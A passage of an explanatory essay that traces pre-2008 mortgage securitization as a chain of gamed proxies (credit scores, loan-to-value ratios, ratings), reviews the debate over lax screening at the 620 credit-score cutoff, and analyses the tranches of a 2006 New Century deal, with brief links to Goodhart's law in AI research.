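# The mortgage securitization chain before 2008 as a series of linked proxies, and what it implies for AI

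## How did mortgages become securities, and what did each firm measure?

Mortgage securitization means pooling home loans and selling investors the right to the borrowers' payments. It lets a pension fund on another continent invest in debt that a local bank would once have held for thirty years. The practice is decades old in the United States, but from the late 1990s it spread to riskier borrowers and grew rapidly until house prices began to fall nationwide in late 2006. Borrowers then defaulted in large numbers, many securities with the highest credit ratings lost much of their value, and the losses set off a worldwide banking crisis.

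Every firm between the borrower and the final investor had to judge something it could not observe, such as whether a stranger would still be making payments in ten years. Each firm therefore used a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. One firm's proxy was often an input to the next firm's, so the sequence formed a metric chain. One hypothesis about the crisis is that each firm gamed its own measure a little, raising it in ways that did not serve the underlying goal, and that the distortions grew along the chain until the whole system had mispriced its risks. Some economists reject this hypothesis in favour of a simpler one, that nearly everyone shared the same mistaken belief about house prices. The gaming hypothesis interests researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers also train and judge AI systems by proxies, and one system's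 score can become another's input.

### One loan's route to a bank

In the second quarter of 2006, New Century Financial, the country's second-largest subprime lender, made 3,949 loans that went into a single pool worth $881 million. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) uses this pool as its running example, and the pool is useful here for following one loan.

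The average borrower in the pool owed about $223,000, roughly 80 percent of the house's appraised value, and had a credit score of 626. The score, known as FICO after the company that devised it, summarizes a person's borrowing history as a number between 300 and 850. American bank regulators treated a score of 660 or below as one mark of a subprime borrower, alongside recent missed payments, a bankruptcy, or debts that took half of the borrower's income. The 80 percent figure is the loan-to-value ratio, which shows how far the price of the house can fall before the debt exceeds it. Both numbers are hard information, which is passed along with the loan file. Loan officers also learn soft information, such as that an applicant's employer seems to be in trouble, which they don't record and which stays in the branch.

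Most of the loans had an interest rate that was fixed for two years and then floated. In the simplest version, the borrower paid 8.64 percent at first and then a market rate plus 6.22 percentage points. Ashcraft and Schuermann calculated that, even if market rates didn't change, the monthly payment would rise by 14 percent in the twenty-fifth month and by another 12 percent six months later. A borrower who initially spent 40 percent of income on the mortgage would then spend just over 50 percent. They suggest that lenders probably made such loans expecting the borrower to refinance before the increase, which is easy if the house has gained value but hard otherwise.

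New Century sold the loans to a subsidiary of Goldman Sachs rather than wait to see whether the borrowers would repay. A lender of this kind earned fees from the borrower and a premium from the buyer of the loan. It might sell loans with a face value of $100 million for $102 million, and then lend again. Goldman was the securitizer, the firm that buys loans, pools them and issues securities against the pool. It moved the loans into a trust, a legal shell whose only business was to hold them, so that creditors could not claim them if New Century or Goldman went bankrupt. A separate company collected the borrowers' payments for a yearly fee of half a percent. The trust paid for the loans by issuing mortgage-backed securities (MBS), which are paid from a pool of mortgages.

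These were private-label MBS. The older kind came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that set strict rules for the loans they bought and guaranteed investors against default. Private-label securitizers gave no such guarantee. McCoy, Pavlov and Wachter (2009) point out in *Systemic Risk Through Securitization* that private-label securities were also hard to trade because their terms varied from deal to deal, so investors relied on rating agencies rather than market prices to judge their risk.

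The securitizer divided investors' claims on the pool into ranked tranches, with the junior tranches absorbing losses before the senior ones. Subordination is the share of the pool that must be lost before a given tranche loses anything. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) reports that the top-rated tranches of mostly subprime deals had average subordination of 23 percent, compared with 6 percent in deals with safer borrowers. At 23 percent, a pool the size of New Century's would have to lose about $200 million before the holder of a top-rated tranche lost anything. How well subordination protects a tranche depends on default correlation, the degree to which loans default together. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) illustrates this with a pool of two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of default. The senior claim has a 1 percent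 chance of default if the bonds default independently and a 10 percent chance if they always default together.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated the tranches. A letter rating is an opinion about the likelihood of default or the size of the expected loss. The scale starts at AAA, and investors treat everything down to BBB− as "investment grade" and anything lower as speculative. For ordinary corporate bonds, a third agency, Fitch, put the chance of default within ten years at 0.19 percent for AAA and 3.74 percent for BBB. Securitizers wanted the same ratings on their own products because many investors could buy only securities that had them. They also chose the agency and paid for the rating (the "issuer-pays" model). Coval and colleagues report that about 60 percent of the world's structured products, the category that includes these securities, were rated AAA, compared with fewer than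 1 percent of corporate issues.

Issuers often securitized the middle tranches again. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security issued against a pool of other debts, in this case mostly tranches of MBS. A CDO made from BBB tranches had its own junior and senior claims, and the senior ones could receive an AAA rating. A CDO-squared pooled tranches of other CDOs in the same way. Ratings were inputs to this process as well as outputs, since the contracts of an actively managed CDO set limits on the average rating of the assets its manager could buy.

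Suppose, finally, that a bank buys an AAA tranche. The bank must hold regulatory capital, which is its own funding that absorbs losses, in an amount based on the risk weights of its assets. American rules tied some of those weights to credit ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, noted in its 2011 report that regulation encouraged many investors to buy highly rated securities or restricted them to these. The rating was now what mattered to the bank, which was several contracts removed from the borrower with a score of 626. Gorton (2008), in *The Panic of 2007*, traces the panic itself to this distance, arguing that with so many interlinked securities and vehicles, nobody knew how large the losses were or who would bear them.

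New Century filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. In July, about a year after the trust issued its securities, the agencies downgraded the junior tranches.

### How large the market became

Using the same database as the investment banks, Cordell and colleagues count $5.8 trillion of loans placed in private-label MBS between 1998 and 2007. About $3.3 trillion were prime or "Alt-A" loans. Alt-A borrowers had good credit but borrowed on looser terms, often without proving their income. The remaining $2.5 trillion were mostly subprime.

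Subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to more than $500 billion in 2006 (Keys, Piskorski and colleagues, 2013, *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust*). Its share of all new mortgage lending rose from 6 percent in the early 2000s to 20 percent in 2006. Lenders also sold more of their subprime and Alt-A loans to securitizers, from under half in 2001 to over 80 percent in 2006. Wall Street's private-label securities grew from 24 percent of all new mortgage-backed securities in 2003 to 55 percent in 2005, overtaking those of the government-sponsored companies (McCoy and colleagues).

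The CDO market was much smaller. Cordell and colleagues identify 727 CDOs that held mortgage securities, together worth $641 billion. Almost two thirds of them date from 2006 and 2007, and 48 were CDO-squareds, together worth $31 billion.

The best-known measure of subprime loans, the average credit score, rose slightly between 2001 and 2006, from 605 to 623, but the loans became riskier in other ways. In the data that Ashcraft and Schuermann compiled, the share of borrowers who fully documented their income fell from 71.5 to 57.7 percent over those years, and the share with a second mortgage that the first lender did not know about rose from 2.8 to 27.5 percent. Lenders gaming the score could have produced this pattern, but so could lenders who believed that rising house prices would protect them if borrowers ran into trouble.

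### Goodhart's law

The idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote a paper on Britain's experience of managing the money supply. Economists had found regular statistical relations between the quantity of money and variables such as interest rates and incomes, and governments hoped to use them. Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark became known as Goodhart's law, and people now also apply it to school tests and hospital waiting lists.

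Goodhart's law became vague as its use spread. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant had AI partly in mind, because they think the damage depends on how much optimizing power someone applies to the proxy.

Regressional failure is the simplest. Suppose a proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. Selecting the cases with the highest M favours both high G and high noise, so G will predictably turn out lower than M. An investor who buys the pools that a credit model ranks as safest will get some that rank there only because the model underestimated their risk. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four failures to overcome, because a buyer who knows roughly how noisy the measure is can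 discount the score accordingly.

Extremal failure is harder to anticipate. It happens when selection pushes into a range where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, default rates among borrowers who proved their income and made a down payment are a poor guide to default rates among borrowers who did neither.

In causal failure, acting on a measure changes how it relates to what it is meant to track. When lenders lend more freely because house prices are rising, they help push prices up further. This improves loan-to-value ratios without making borrowers better able to repay.

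Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a lender that works out which loan features a rating model omits can make more loans with those features. Ashcraft and Schuermann thought this had happened. They argued that a lender with little capital behind its promises "could easily arbitrage rating agency models" because the models' historical data showed only a weak link between aggressive lending and losses.

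Regressional and extremal failures can occur even when every firm acts in good faith, so a proxy's failure is not by itself evidence that anyone gamed it. Much of the argument about the crisis depends on distinguishing gaming from good-faith failure.

The severity of the failure depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error, and varies the distribution of the error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak, and selecting strongly for high proxy scores is wasteful but still does some good. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and choosing the highest scorers does harm. Whether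 mortgage models had such errors is an empirical question, but a model that is nearly right in ordinary years and badly wrong when house prices fall everywhere at once might have them.

The scheme so far covers one measure at a time. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends it to several parties that optimize without coordinating. In one of the paper's models, pushing on the metric helps everyone until the combined push passes a threshold, beyond which it harms them. If the threshold is 10 and four firms each push by 3, no firm comes near it alone, but their combined push of 12 crosses it. The idea that moderate gaming could have disastrous results is therefore at least coherent. But Manheim assumes the threshold, and the parties in the model all push on a single system. In the mortgage chain, each firm worked on what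 the previous one had delivered, so errors could compound, cancel or pass through unchanged.

### What each firm steered by

The table sets out the chain for the four kinds of firm that matter most.

| Actor | What others relied on it to secure | Proxy it optimized | Who used that proxy next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Loans that borrowers could repay | Loan volume | Securitizers, which needed loans to fill their pools and judged them by credit score and loan-to-value ratio |
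| Securitizer | Securities whose promised payments the pool could cover | Rating obtained per dollar of subordination | Banks, CDO managers and other investors, who took the rating as their measure of safety |
| Rating agency | An accurate estimate of credit risk | Fees and market share | Nobody downstream used the fees; investors and bank regulators used the ratings that earned them |
| Bank | Enough capital to survive its losses | Return on regulatory capital | Shareholders, who compared banks by their returns, and regulators, who watched the capital behind them |

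The third column mixes proxies for loan quality with private incentives. Lenders made money from loan volume and rating agencies made it from fees, but neither needed to believe that volume or fees measured the quality of the loans. The FCIC found such incentives throughout the CDO business, where managers, underwriters, agencies and guarantors collected fees based on the dollar value of what they sold, and "volume equaled fees equaled bonuses". McCoy and colleagues add that competition left little room for restraint, because lenders who kept their standards lost business to those who relaxed them.

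The credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the letter rating and the risk weight were proxies in the strict sense, because each stood in for something its users wanted to know. One way to identify such a proxy is to ask what its users would do if they learned it was misleading. An investor who learned that an AAA rating was too generous would pay less for the security. A lender that learned its record volume included many bad loans would have no comparable reason to change course if it had already sold them and had little capital to buy any back.

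Two entries in the table combine a proxy with a private incentive. In "rating obtained per dollar of subordination", the rating is a proxy for safety, and the incentive is to obtain it with less subordination. Senior claims sell for more than junior ones, so the securitizer gains when a smaller junior layer can support the same AAA rating. In return on regulatory capital, the return is what the bank wants for itself, and the capital requirement is the regulators' proxy for how much the bank could lose. A bank can raise this ratio by earning more or by finding assets whose capital requirements are too low for their risk.

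Incentives and proxies cause harm in combination. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, when someone offers an agent an incentive, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the other party's metric, so it now also has a reason to raise the metric. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) argues more broadly that any proxy that decides who wins a competition will become a target for the competitors. It also argues that one reason such proxies are imperfect to begin with is that the decision cannot wait for the outcome. A securitizer, for example, had to price a thirty-year loan within months of its signing, using the numbers in the loan file.

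The distinction matters because the two faults need different fixes. Having investors pay the rating agencies would not improve a default model estimated on years of rising house prices, and a better model would not give a lender any reason to care about a loan after selling it.

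## Did lenders screen borrowers less once they could sell the loans?

Lenders that sold their loans, as New Century did, collected their fees and premiums long before anyone knew whether the borrowers would repay. Many of them also relied on mortgage brokers, independent agents who find borrowers and send in their applications. A broker typically earns a fee only if the loan closes. Careful checking therefore took time and lost business for both lenders and brokers.

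### What a check is worth

An invented example shows how selling changes the lender's calculation. Suppose 1,000 people with a credit score of 620 apply for loans of $200,000 each. Eight hundred of them have steady incomes, and 4 percent of these will default. The other 200 are about to lose their jobs, and 30 percent of these will default. A loan officer can call employers and ask some questions for $200 per applicant, which identifies three quarters of this second group. Each default costs whoever holds the loan $60,000. Before default losses, a loan is worth $10,000 to a lender that keeps it, while a lender that sells it receives a premium of 2 percent, or $4,000.

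| | Loans made | Defaults | Default rate | Lender's profit if it keeps the loans | Lender's profit if it sells them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer makes the calls | 850 | 47 | 5.5% | $5.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Officer doesn't | 1,000 | 92 | 9.2% | $4.5 million | $4.0 million |

The calls earn the first kind of lender an extra $1 million and cost the second kind $800,000, even though the applicants are the same and nobody has lied.

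If investors know that lenders have stopped calling employers, they should pay about $2,200 less for each loan to cover the extra defaults. But the lower price doesn't lead lenders to resume the calls, because a lender can't prove to a distant buyer that it made them. Selling loans can therefore make them worse even when every investor knows the calls have stopped. Selling leads to mispricing only if investors value the loans as though lenders were still making the calls.

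Several things could have kept lenders careful. They usually had to take back a loan that defaulted within about three months of the sale, they had reputations to protect, and securitizers did some checking of their own. Selling loans was also not new. Bubb and Kaufman point out in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* that securitizers took 65.3 percent of new mortgage lending in 1993, almost as much as the 67.6 percent they took in 2006. We therefore need data to tell whether lenders actually became careless.

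### The jump at 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, looked for borrowers who were almost identical except in how easily a lender could sell their loans. Simply comparing sold loans with kept loans doesn't answer the question, because the two groups may differ in risk for other reasons. The fact that securitization and defaults rose together is also weak evidence, because house prices, interest rates and loan terms were changing in the same years. The researchers thought they had found the borrowers they needed on either side of a credit score of 620.

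In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised lenders to be cautious with applicants whose credit scores were below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private investors adopted the number as a rule of thumb when they began buying subprime loans, so a loan to a borrower who scored 621 was easier to sell than a loan to one who scored 619. The difference between those two scores is mostly noise, so if lenders checked the first borrower less carefully because they expected to sell the loan, there should be more defaults just above 620 than just below it.

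This method, called a regression discontinuity design, fits one smooth curve to the data below the cutoff and another to the data above it, then measures the gap between the curves at the cutoff. Keys and colleagues applied it to more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, taken from a database that covered about 90 percent of securitized subprime loans. Their main results concern low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income and sometimes no proof of assets. A loan officer's own enquiries should matter most for these loans, because the file contains little other information.

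"Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?" found an average of 110 percent more low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 than just below it. The excess ranged from 73 to 193 percent depending on the year. Population differences don't explain the jump, because the number of Americans at each credit score changes smoothly. Loan terms also barely changed at the cutoff. In 2005, for example, interest rates averaged 8.2 percent and differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point between the two sides.

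Loans just above 620 were more likely to default within two years than loans just below it, although they should have been very slightly safer. The difference was 10 to 25 percent of the average default rate, which was about 5 percent, so it was between half a percentage point and one point. It was larger for later loans. Among those made in 2006, the default rate 10 to 15 months after origination was 4.4 points higher just above the cutoff, against an average of 15.5 percent. The gap appeared about four months after origination, roughly when lenders no longer had to take the loans back.

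Keys and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. They repeated the calculation treating every other score as the cutoff, and the jumps at 620 were far outside the range of the rest. They also found a gap of about 15 percent among independent mortgage companies, which kept no loans of their own and so could not have been holding back the good ones. For loans with full documentation, the rule-of-thumb cutoff seemed to be 600. The number of securitized loans again doubled there, but defaults did not change significantly. This fits their account, because a loan officer has less to discover about a borrower whose payslips are already in the file.

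Their last test used two state laws against predatory lending. Georgia's law, which took effect in October 2002, exposed buyers of mortgages to unlimited damages for a lender's violations, and rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools that contained Georgia loans. New Jersey passed a similar law, and both states soon weakened their laws. The jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the strict versions were in force and came back afterwards. Keys and colleagues inferred that the cutoff depended on how easily lenders could sell the loans.

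### A different origin for the cutoff

Bubb and Kaufman accept that loan numbers and defaults jump at a credit score of 620 but dispute the cause. They examined what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had asked of lenders. In a 1995 letter, Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of applicants above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and "a particularly detailed review of all aspects of the borrower's credit history" for those below 620. Loans below 620 remained eligible for purchase, but lenders who sold to Fannie and Freddie were bound by contract to carry out the required review.

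Software spread the rule further. Most lenders ran applications through a program written by Fannie or Freddie, which approved some applicants and referred others to a human underwriter. An applicant with a score of 619 was much more likely to be referred than one with a score of 620. Lenders used the same programs for loans they meant to keep or sell to private securitizers, so they would have looked harder at the applicant with 619 no matter who was going to own the loan.

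A short model shows why a sensible lender might want such a rule even if it sold no loans. Let *x* be the share of borrowers at a given score who will repay. Investigating an applicant costs *c* and exposes a future defaulter with probability *s*. Each exposed defaulter saves the lender the whole loan, which the model sets at 1, so an investigation saves (1 − *x*)*s* on average. The lender should investigate when this exceeds *c*, which happens when *x* is below 1 − *c*/*s*. If an investigation costs 1 percent of the loan and catches half of the defaulters, the cutoff falls where 98 percent of borrowers repay. The default rate then roughly doubles, from about 1 percent just below the cutoff, where the lender rejects half of the defaulters, to 2 percent just above it, where the lender investigates nobody.

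The two explanations predict different things about the share of loans that lenders sold. If the ease of selling caused the laxity, this share should also jump at 620. The main database in the original study contained only securitized loans, so it could not be used to test this. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans the lenders had kept. Among loans made from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie or Freddie to buy, the default rate jumped at 620 by 3.3 percentage points, from 23.2 percent, while the share sold fell by 0.6 points. At 660, the other cutoff in Freddie's letter, defaults jumped by 2.1 points and the share sold barely changed. Among "jumbo" loans, which were too large for Fannie and Freddie and could be sold only to private buyers, defaults rose by 3.4 points at 620 and the share sold rose by 2 points.

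The number of securitized loans at a given score is the number of loans made multiplied by the share that lenders sell, so it can jump simply because lenders approve more people. Bubb and Kaufman also applied the original study's reasoning to the loans that lenders had kept. The number of these loans rose by about 40 percent at 620 and their default rate rose by 6.5 points, which by that reasoning would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

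Private-label securitization, which was supposed to have produced the cutoff, almost stopped in 2008, but the cutoff remained. Loan numbers and defaults still jumped at 620 among loans made in 2008 and early 2009, and the jump in loan numbers was largest in 2009 and 2010.

Bubb and Kaufman note that both state laws restricted risky lending directly, so the laws could have changed defaults at 620 without affecting anyone's ability to sell loans. The share of loans sold also did not fall relative to neighbouring states while the laws were in force.

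### The reply, and what survives

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, answered that the critics had combined two different markets. Fannie and Freddie policed their lenders closely and private buyers did not, so combining the two would hide a change that occurred only in the private market. When they separated the markets, low-documentation loans sold to private buyers showed both the extra defaults and a higher chance of sale above a credit score of 620. Loans above 620 also sold faster, by more than a month according to the 2013 survey by Keys and colleagues. That difference matters to a lender that relies on short-term credit and bears the risk of default until it finds a buyer.

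In a reply, *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) disputed the separation of loans by market. At least 18 percent of the smaller loans in their data had belonged to Fannie or Freddie at one time and to a private securitizer at another, so a lender could not have known in advance which market a loan was for. Even among loans that Fannie and Freddie had bought, they found a 3.2-point jump in defaults. The other team had found no jump among those loans, a result Bubb and Kaufman could not reproduce.

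They also objected to studying low-documentation loans separately. Asking for proof of income is part of screening, and lenders asked for it less often above 620, so the mix of borrowers in the low-documentation group changes at the cutoff. Just below 620, 22 percent of low-documentation loans defaulted, compared with 25 percent of fully documented ones. Just above it, 30 percent of low-documentation loans defaulted, compared with 26 percent of fully documented ones. This suggests that the riskiest applicants avoided documenting their income when lenders didn't require it.

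The size of the effects also counts against the original account. In the other team's reply, data from a single lender showed the share of loans sold rising by 1.7 percentage points at 620, from over 90 percent, while the default rate rose by about 10 points, from 12 percent. Bubb and Kaufman doubt that such a small change in the chance of selling a loan could nearly double defaults, and they seem to be right. It seems more likely that lenders looked less closely above 620 because they were following their instructions and software.

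The evidence at 620 therefore doesn't establish that securitization made lenders careless. The ease of selling may still have added to the jump in the private low-documentation market, but Freddie Mac's rule would have produced a jump there anyway. Both sides agree that lenders examined applicants less closely above 620 and that the loans were worse as a result. At that cutoff, a higher score predicted a higher chance of default, because lenders used the score to decide how much else to find out about a borrower. The episode also shows that a buyer with enough market power can make lenders screen. Fannie and Freddie did this with contracts and software, for loans they were going to own.

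Other studies, reviewed in a 2013 survey by Keys and colleagues, don't depend on the 620 cutoff. Amiyatosh Purnanandam used the sudden closure of the private-label market to compare loans banks had made to sell with their other loans, and concluded that banks that sold many loans spent less on screening. Wei Jiang, Ashlyn Nelson and Edward Vytlacil studied a large subprime lender and found that loans from brokers performed significantly worse than those from the lender's own staff. Loans also tended to be better in states with stricter broker laws, several of which gave brokers something to lose by making them post a bond. None of this evidence is as clean as an experiment, since brokers may simply have served riskier customers, but it all suggests that lenders and brokers screened less carefully when they had less to lose from bad loans.

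### Default models fitted to an earlier market

Careless screening can also cause people downstream to underestimate risk if they rely on only the numbers in the loan file. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, suppose a securitizer builds a model from loans made while officers were still calling employers. The model estimates that borrowers with a score of 620 default 5.5 percent of the time. When the calls stop, the rate rises to 9.2 percent. The applicants are the same and every entry in the file is still accurate, but the model now underestimates the default rate by two fifths.

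The error would be much smaller for applicants with high scores. If only 10 in 1,000 of them had shaky jobs, and the default rates were otherwise the same, ending the calls would raise their default rate from about 4.1 to 4.3 percent. A model that fails for this reason should therefore be least accurate for the applicants for whom the phone calls mattered most.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this pattern in subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006, when the share securitized rose from about 30 to almost 85 percent. They start with a theoretical model much like the example, in which a lender sees a borrower's hard information for free, must pay for soft information, and expects to sell some fraction of its loans. Soft information is worth buying only for borrowers whose hard information is middling, since the strongest applicants will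 get a loan anyway and the weakest won't. The lender stops buying it once the fraction of loans it expects to sell passes a certain level. Some bad borrowers it would have turned away then get loans at the same interest rate as everyone else with their score.

One sign of weaker screening would be that interest rates came to depend on hard information alone. Rajan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in rates could be explained by the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio. Together these explained about 3 percent in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006. (Later estimates, which pool the first four years, show a rise from 9 to 46 percent.) Rates for people with the same score also converged, faster among low scorers. Two borrowers with a score of 580 might have paid quite different rates in the late 1990s because a lender had learned something about each of them, but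 by 2006 they were likely to pay much the same.

Defaults became harder to predict as lenders relied more on the score, which suggests that they did not rely on it more because it had become more accurate. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, using the information available to investors, and applied it to later loans. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted within two years, and the model missed more than half of those defaults. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios, and from 2003 onwards they were larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones. As a check, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to the earliest low-documentation loans, and it predicted defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000 with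 almost no error on average.

Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. They can't explain the results for loans made up to 2004, because the national price index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, but they plainly matter for the last two years of loans. The table gives the average gap between actual and predicted default rates, in percentage points, for three versions of the model.

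| Loans made in | Fitted to 1997–2000 only | Refitted each year on all earlier loans | Refitted, and told how house prices would actually move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

In the last column, the model also uses the change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. About half of the error from the middle column remains. Rajan and colleagues attribute that remainder to the loss of soft information, but house prices may explain more of it than they allow. The model's estimate of how borrowers respond to prices comes mainly from years in which prices rose. A borrower whose house is worth less than the mortgage can't get out of trouble by selling or refinancing, and a statewide average is a poor measure of how many people were in that position.

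A more general weakness is that Rajan and colleagues had no data on how many loans each lender sold, so they compared different years, and much else about subprime lending changed between 1997 and 2006. The result points to screening because the errors were worst among borrowers whose files contained the least information. This is good evidence that borrowers with the same recorded numbers became riskier, but weaker evidence that the reason was loan sales rather than a shared faith in rising house prices.

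Rajan and colleagues describe the failure as a case of the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism of policy models. A model estimated from past behaviour stops working when the conditions that produced that behaviour change. More data doesn't necessarily help, because another decade of old loans would only have given the default model more precise estimates for a market in which loan officers still screened borrowers closely.

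### False entries in the loan file

Every number in the loan file has been true so far, but borrowers, brokers and lenders can also falsify entries. When a lender neglects soft information, the credit score is still accurate but predicts repayment less well. A falsified entry makes the record itself wrong, so even a model that correctly relates true income or true house value to default will give the wrong answer.

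In *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, Gamba and Hennesy work out what happens when borrowers can misreport their data at a cost. An analyst has honest data from before anyone used a model to set interest rates. In those data the probability of repayment is *F*(*a* + *bx*), where *x* is some fact about the borrower, *b* measures how much that fact matters, and *F* turns the total into a probability. The analyst announces the formula, and the lender uses it to set each interest rate. New borrowers then report a figure higher than their true *x* if the interest they save exceeds the cost of the deception.

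The weakest borrowers save the most interest by appearing safer than they are. Suppose a lender recovers nothing after a default and needs only to break even. It must charge 25 percent to a borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying and 5.3 percent to one with a 95 percent chance. Appearing three percentage points more likely to repay saves the first borrower 4.5 points of interest and the second 3.2. Exaggeration will therefore be most common among the weakest borrowers, where a loan officer's private knowledge is also most useful.

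When the analyst later re-estimates the formula from the new borrowers, *a*, *b* or both are lower than before, so the same reported figure implies a smaller chance of repayment. This is a precise form of Goodhart's law. The exception is a fact that never predicted anything (*b* = 0), because borrowers have no reason to inflate a number the lender ignores. The reported figure becomes less informative when some borrowers inflate it and others who report the same figure do not. If all borrowers exaggerate by the same amount, the analyst can subtract that amount and predict as well as before. In one version of the model, where lying always adds a fixed amount and the fact is a strong predictor, the analyst does best by making the formula steeper, so that everyone finds it worthwhile to lie.

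Credit scores were fairly hard to falsify. According to the company behind the score, raising it takes three to six months. Rajan and colleagues also looked for borrowers whose scores dropped soon after they got their loans, which would suggest temporary inflation. Such drops were more common among high scorers, the opposite of what you would expect if weak borrowers had inflated their scores. They were also no more common for low-documentation loans.

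The loan-to-value ratio was easier to manipulate because it depends on a price that the buyer and seller report. Suppose a house is worth $200,000, but the contract says $220,000 and the seller secretly gives $20,000 back to the buyer. A $176,000 loan is then recorded as 80 percent of the house's value when it is really 88 percent. The 2013 survey by Keys and colleagues cites research by Itzhak Ben-David, which found that such inflated prices were common in low-income neighbourhoods and associated with high default rates later. Loan sellers could overstate the loans' quality and earn higher fees. The undisclosed second mortgages that Ashcraft and Schuermann counted had a similar effect, since the borrower had less money at stake in the house than the file suggested.

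According to the survey by Keys and colleagues, one large subprime lender that later went bankrupt had recorded in its own database which borrowers were self-employed, but did not pass this information on to the investors who bought the loans. Self-employment usually means a less predictable income, and it was more common among borrowers with credit scores just above 620 than among those just below.

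In practice, neglect is hard to separate from fraud. Rajan and colleagues count the quality of an appraisal as soft information, because a lender that spends some time checking can often find out that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. A lender that has stopped checking will pass on the false figure in good faith. The extra defaults then result from both the lie and the missing check, and the buyer cannot tell from the loan file how much each contributed.

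## How were securities built to obtain high ratings?

Whatever the quality of the loans it bought, a securitizer such as Goldman Sachs did best by selling the largest possible share of the pool as AAA, with the least subordination the rating agencies would allow. Ratings had been part of the private-label business from early on. Lewis Ranieri, one of its pioneers, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that policymakers had asked how buyers would judge anything so complicated, and that one answer was that "it had to have a rating".

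### The New Century deal, layer by layer

The trust that held New Century's loans, GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, issued sixteen classes of debt. Moody's and Standard & Poor's agreed on the rating of each. The table groups the classes, using figures that Ashcraft and Schuermann took from the prospectus.

| Layer | Amount | Share of pool | Pool losses at which it starts to lose | Yearly interest above the market rate |
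|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $699.5 million | 79.35% | 20.65% | 0.07 to 0.24 points |
| AA | $81.1 million | 9.20% | 11.45% | 0.30 to 0.32 points |
| A | $43.2 million | 4.90% | 6.55% | 0.35 to 0.46 points |
| BBB | $30.4 million | 3.45% | 3.10% | 0.90 to 2.05 points |
| BB | $15.0 million | 1.70% | 1.40% | 2.50 points |
| Class X (unrated) | $12.3 million | 1.40% | 0% | Whatever is left over |

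Almost a third of the borrowers had credit scores below 600, yet 97 percent of the pool backed investment-grade debt.

The holder of Class X, unlike holders of the other layers, owned the trust's surplus. The trust held $881.5 million of loans but had issued only $869.2 million of debt, a difference known as overcollateralization. The holder also had a claim to the excess spread, which is the interest left after the trust has paid everyone else. Borrowers initially paid an average of 8.30 percent. Investors received 5.55 percent, the companies that collected and oversaw the payments took 0.51 percent, and a contract protecting the trust against interest-rate changes cost 0.13 percent. The remaining 2.11 percent, about $18.6 million a year on the original balance, covered losses as they occurred, and anything left after that went to Class X.

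The holder of Class X therefore bore the first loss. But foreclosures take time, while the excess spread arrived every month. By August 2007 Class X had received $16.1 million, more than its face value, although 7.6 percent of the remaining loans were already in foreclosure. Ashcraft and Schuermann warn against treating this as a profit, because the holder had probably paid more than face value. Still, the party that bore the first losses could recover much of its money before most of them arrived.

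The AAA classes had substantial protection. They were to receive all repaid principal for roughly the first three years, so the share of the remaining pool that would absorb losses before them grew. Using a method devised by the bank UBS, Ashcraft and Schuermann projected in late 2007 that the pool would lose 8.6 percent over its life, or about 17 percent on harsher assumptions. Both figures are below the 20.65 percent at which AAA investors would start to lose principal. The BBB classes were much more exposed. Dealers estimated that excess spread let the average BBB− bond withstand losses of about 9 percent, and this deal's BBB− class had less subordination than average.

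### What a thinner cushion was worth

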